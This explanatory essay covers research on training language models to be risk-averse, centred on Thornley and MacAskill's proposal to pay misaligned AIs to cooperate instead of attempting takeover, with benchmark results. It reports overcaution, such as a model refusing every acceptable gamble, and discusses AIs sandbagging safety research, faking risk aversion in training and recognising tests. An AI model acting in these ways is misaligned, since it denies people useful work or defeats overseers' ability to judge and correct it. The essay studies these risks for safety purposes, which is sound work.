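A program that checks an agent's actions from outside applies its rule every time it runs. A language model is not guaranteed to follow a rule that its developers describe in the prompt or teach through training examples, so they have to check whether its choices fit the rule. They can train and test it on as many small decisions as they like, but they cannot let it ruin companies over and over to teach it caution. Any caution the model shows when the stakes are catastrophic has to carry over from cases where they were small.

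Describing the rule in a prompt does not reliably make a model follow it. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested six language models on questions that scored right answers, wrong answers and refusals differently. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and a refusal scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Telling the models how they would be scored improved their results when the penalty for a wrong answer was large but not when it was small, and the models did not act rationally in either case. According to *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), further training changes a model's attitude to risk more effectively than prompting does.

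### A utility function with a ceiling

The most detailed research on trained caution concerns risk aversion. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for it in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which Forethought published in June 2026. They worry that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might rebel because it has little to lose, so they suggest paying it to cooperate. But if the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would cooperate only for more than half the universe. They therefore propose training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last.

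Their target is the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−*αw*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and *α* sets how risk-averse it is. (This is exponential utility, which also came up as the equivalent of Hansen and Sargent's rule.) The second term shrinks towards zero as wealth grows, so utility never exceeds 1. With *α* = 0.01, the utility of $100 is 0.63 and that of $500 is 0.993, which leaves less than 0.007 for any larger fortune to add.

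Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it unlimited wealth and will otherwise leave it with nothing. The expected utility of rebelling is then at most 0.5. If it cooperates, it expects humans to pay it $*x* with a probability of 51% and to break their promise otherwise. Cooperating is better if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5.

This requires exp(−0.01*x*) to be below 1/51, so *x* must be above 100 × log 51, or about 393.18. An offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future pay by 10% a year, this is equivalent to being paid about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill advise paying far more, partly in case developers have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk.

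If the AI expects payment with probability *p* and a successful rebellion with probability *r*, the offer must exceed (1/*α*) log(*p*/(*p* − *r*)). If *p* is 90% and *r* is 50%, an offer of $82 is enough. If *r* is as high as *p*, no offer is large enough, however much wealth the rebellion might bring.

Unlike exponential utility, logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, has no ceiling, so a large enough prize outweighs any fixed payment. Exponential utility also makes the AI's existing wealth irrelevant to its choices. Adding $*c* to every outcome multiplies each exp(−*αw*) by the same factor, exp(−*αc*), so the ranking of the options stays the same. The AI therefore does not become bolder as it gets richer, and its trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing what it already owns or expects to receive. An AI that would refuse each of several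 independent gambles would also refuse them all together, so imagining many repetitions or many copies of itself gives it no reason to be less cautious.

### Large gains and large losses

Under this rule, the AI still has to estimate how likely each outcome is. In the example, it cooperates only because 51 is more than 50. If it overestimated its chance of a successful rebellion by two percentage points, neither the $394 nor even $394 million would stop it. Current agents are overconfident about ordinary tasks, so such an error is easy to imagine.

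The ceiling limits the attraction of huge gains but does not limit losses. Below zero, the function falls ever more steeply. With *α* = 0.01, losing $500 has a utility of about −147 and losing $2,000 about −485 million. The AI will try very hard to avoid a large loss it considers possible. But it will risk a loss of any size if it thinks the loss is unlikely enough, which a loss budget would not allow.

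The agent's choice in the storage problem depends heavily on *α*. A value of 0.01 per dollar makes an AI cheap to pay, but an agent that applied it to the company's money would do nothing. Archiving could lose $20,000, so the agent would archive the data only if the chance that somebody needs it were below roughly one in 10⁸⁷. With *α* = 0.000001, another value that Thornley and MacAskill discuss, it would archive unless that chance were extremely low or above about 74%.

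### Useful agents and overcautious ones

Thornley and MacAskill intend the caution to cover only resources under the AI's own control. They compare the AI to a hedge fund trader, who is usually careful with personal savings but takes larger risks with the fund's money because of how the fund pays bonuses. They also point out that an agent with diminishing marginal utility need not work less hard for each additional dollar, because the utility function describes only which gambles the agent prefers.

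Payment might make a misaligned AI more useful by giving it a reason not to underperform on purpose. Suppose completing a piece of safety research would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while one with *α* = 0.01 would accept $1.99. If nobody can judge the work yet, developers could promise to pay later. An offer of $394 today corresponds to about $633 in five years.

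Too much risk aversion is also dangerous. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With *α* = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With *α* = 0.1, the figures are 0.51 and 0.63, so the AI steals. Developers have much more room to make the AI less risk-averse. With *α* = 0.000001, the payment needed for cooperation rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be a good price for the work of a very capable AI.

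Training can also make models more cautious without anyone intending it. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse in economic tasks. The effect persisted under prompts meant to counter it, and the researchers warn that it can discourage valuable risk-taking.

### Objections to the proposal

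Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI nearly certain it could take over would rebel, because nobody could make payment seem more likely than success. But they argue that weaker AIs, including the same AI earlier in its training, will probably come first, and that these will be less sure of success because any apparent opportunity might be a test. Developers could pay the weaker AIs to reveal their goals and to help align the stronger ones. The plan therefore works only for a limited period, and only if developers use that period to align the stronger AIs.

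A risk-averse AI might also refuse sensible instructions. With *α* = 0.01, an AI that cared about paperclips would give up an almost certain, unlimited gain to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of losing 2,000 of them. Thornley and MacAskill reply that paying the AI often changes this calculation, because it can use the pay to make a disaster less severe. They concede that this does not fully solve the problem, and advise companies not to combine this utility function with a goal such as unconstrained maximisation of human welfare.

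In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that bolder AIs might be preferable because they would attempt hopeless takeovers early, giving people convincing evidence of the danger. The reply was that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, whereas a cautious AI could reveal its goals by how it spent a small payment. The commenter still thought a failed takeover would persuade far more people, but leaned towards risk-averse AIs overall. The commenter also worried that training might produce schemers too cautious to accept any deal.

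Another critic in that discussion objected that caution about resources conflicts with good motives. The critic argued that an AI that sincerely wanted to solve the alignment problem would have to take some risks to get the resources for it. If it worked only for pay, its work would be only as good as people could measure. The objection is strong against making risk aversion the main goal of training, but weaker against using it as a backup, which is how its proponents describe it.

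A reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why anyone who could train an AI to be risk-averse would be unable to align it. Risk aversion is an easier target because trainers can calculate the right choice between two gambles exactly, while they may be unable to tell whether millions of lines of code follow their instructions. Trainers also don't need to instil an exact degree of risk aversion, since many degrees would work. But an AI that already has other goals might fake risk aversion during training. Thornley and MacAskill hope that developers can instil it before an AI understands its situation well enough to fake it. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously, but they are unsure whether the caution would last in a superintelligent AI.

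### From $100 to astronomical prizes

Thornley and five colleagues tested whether such caution carries over to much larger stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD. Its questions ask a model to imagine having its own money and to choose between gambles with stated odds. Training uses prizes of up to $100, while the hardest test uses prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Since no such sums exist, those questions tell the model to treat the figures as quantities of resources.

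In the hardest test, the safe option offers a good chance of a moderate prize, and the risky option offers a smaller chance of an enormous prize. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe option.

| Training on small gambles | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |
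| Preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity during use | 39% |

The target function is almost flat above $500, so a range of 98 orders of magnitude is less demanding than it sounds. A model that has learned this can treat $1 million and the largest prize alike. But utility is only 0.63 at $100, the top of the training range, so the model still had to extend the curve beyond the amounts it was trained on.

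Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3, in Gemma-3-12B and in Llama-3.1-8B. The caution partly carried over to gambles with computing time, lives saved and a user's money. They also trained a reward model, which picked the correctly cautious reasoning over the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs. Recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, so this result does not show that a model would act cautiously.

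The best-trained models still took the risky option about 30% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe. If an agent faced five such choices and its errors were independent, it would take at least one ruinous gamble about 83% of the time.

### Newer models and other formats

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Thornley also co-wrote, repeated three of these methods on four newer models and added a fourth method. For the fourth, the researchers wrote descriptions of a cautious character, which included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the utility function itself. They put a description in the prompt of one copy of the model, then trained a second copy, without the prompt, to respond as the first would to 960 open-ended situations. None of these situations was a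 menu of gambles with listed odds.

The table shows the rate of safe choices at astronomical stakes. The last column, for character training, shows the best of 12 descriptions for each model, chosen by its results on this test and two similar ones. The other methods had one run each, so the comparison favors character training.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | With ties | Preference optimisation | Character training |
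|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 69% | 46% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 12% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4% | 63% | 58% | 7% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 34% | 87% | 4% | 97% |

No method worked well on all four models, and a developer could not have predicted one model's results from another's. Models sometimes became less cautious as the stakes grew. For example, the fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B chose safely 59% of the time at medium stakes, 50% at high stakes and 34% at astronomical stakes.

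Dhoot and colleagues then varied the format by hiding the decision inside a larger task, having the model act through a software tool, replacing the odds with words such as "likely", or asking it to divide a budget. After character training, both Qwen models did far better in these formats than on the original menus, and chose correctly in 97% and 100% of the tool tasks. In the original test, models were told to think briefly and return only a label, which may explain the difference. The fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B usually put the whole budget into the gamble, so whatever it had learned from the menus did not extend to dividing a budget.

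Gemma-4-31B, which had the best score in the table, failed in the opposite way. After character training, it made the safe choice in every tool task, so a test that counted only safe choices would have rated it nearly perfect. But it also turned down all 64 gambles in a test where a correctly cautious agent should accept, and put none of its budget into any gamble. The untrained model had accepted all 64. Training had apparently taught it to refuse risk of any kind, which would leave it unable to act in the storage problem.

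Character training also made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%, depending on which cautious description was used. Part of that increase may come from the training method, since a description of the caretaker of a small-town mineral museum also raised the rate, to 53%. On Gemma-4-31B, the museum description had no such effect, while the cautious ones raised the rate from 7% to between 12% and 52%. This preference could undermine the plan to pay AIs years later for work that nobody can yet judge, because an impatient AI would demand a much larger payment.

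### Other kinds of trained caution

Researchers have also trained models to avoid their worst results rather than to improve their average. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained this way earned a higher average reward on the least favourable prompts than one trained with ordinary RLHF. These prompts were hard examples of a familiar task, so the result is evidence that the model handles bad cases better, but not that its caution would hold at much higher stakes. The method also teaches models to avoid low training scores, whereas Thornley and MacAskill want AIs to be cautious about resources in the world.

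*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that takes the desired degree of caution as an input, so users can change it without retraining the model. The model can also handle degrees of caution between those it saw in training, but this interpolation doesn't help with a catastrophe, which lies outside the training range. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine a different kind of change in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. They train agents to be cautious about other agents' behaviour and test them with unfamiliar partners. An agent that passes this test might still be reckless in other tasks, such as managing a database.

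### What written gambles can show

Written gambles are an easy way to find faults in a model. If a model picks the ruinous option when given the odds, nobody should trust it with a real decision of that kind. A good result is weaker evidence that the model can be trusted. The tests by Dhoot and colleagues used 200 questions at each level of stakes, and even a perfect score would leave a failure rate of up to 1.5% plausible.

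The questions also leave out much of what makes real decisions difficult, because they list every outcome and usually give exact odds. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI might be cautious at a roulette table, where the odds are clear, but not when it considers rebelling, where the odds are unclear. They suggest rewarding AIs during ordinary training by a formula that makes the average reward rise and fall with the desired utility, so that nobody has to know what odds the AI assigns. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, compares 20 models on gambles with stated odds and on gambles they had to judge from past results, and reports a contrast between reasoning models and conversational ones. A test with stated odds may therefore poorly predict how some models behave when they have to learn the odds.

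A bad answer to a hypothetical question has no consequences for the model or anyone else. A capable AI might recognise the question as a test and give the answer its trainers want. Real prizes would make the test more convincing, but developers can afford them only at small stakes.
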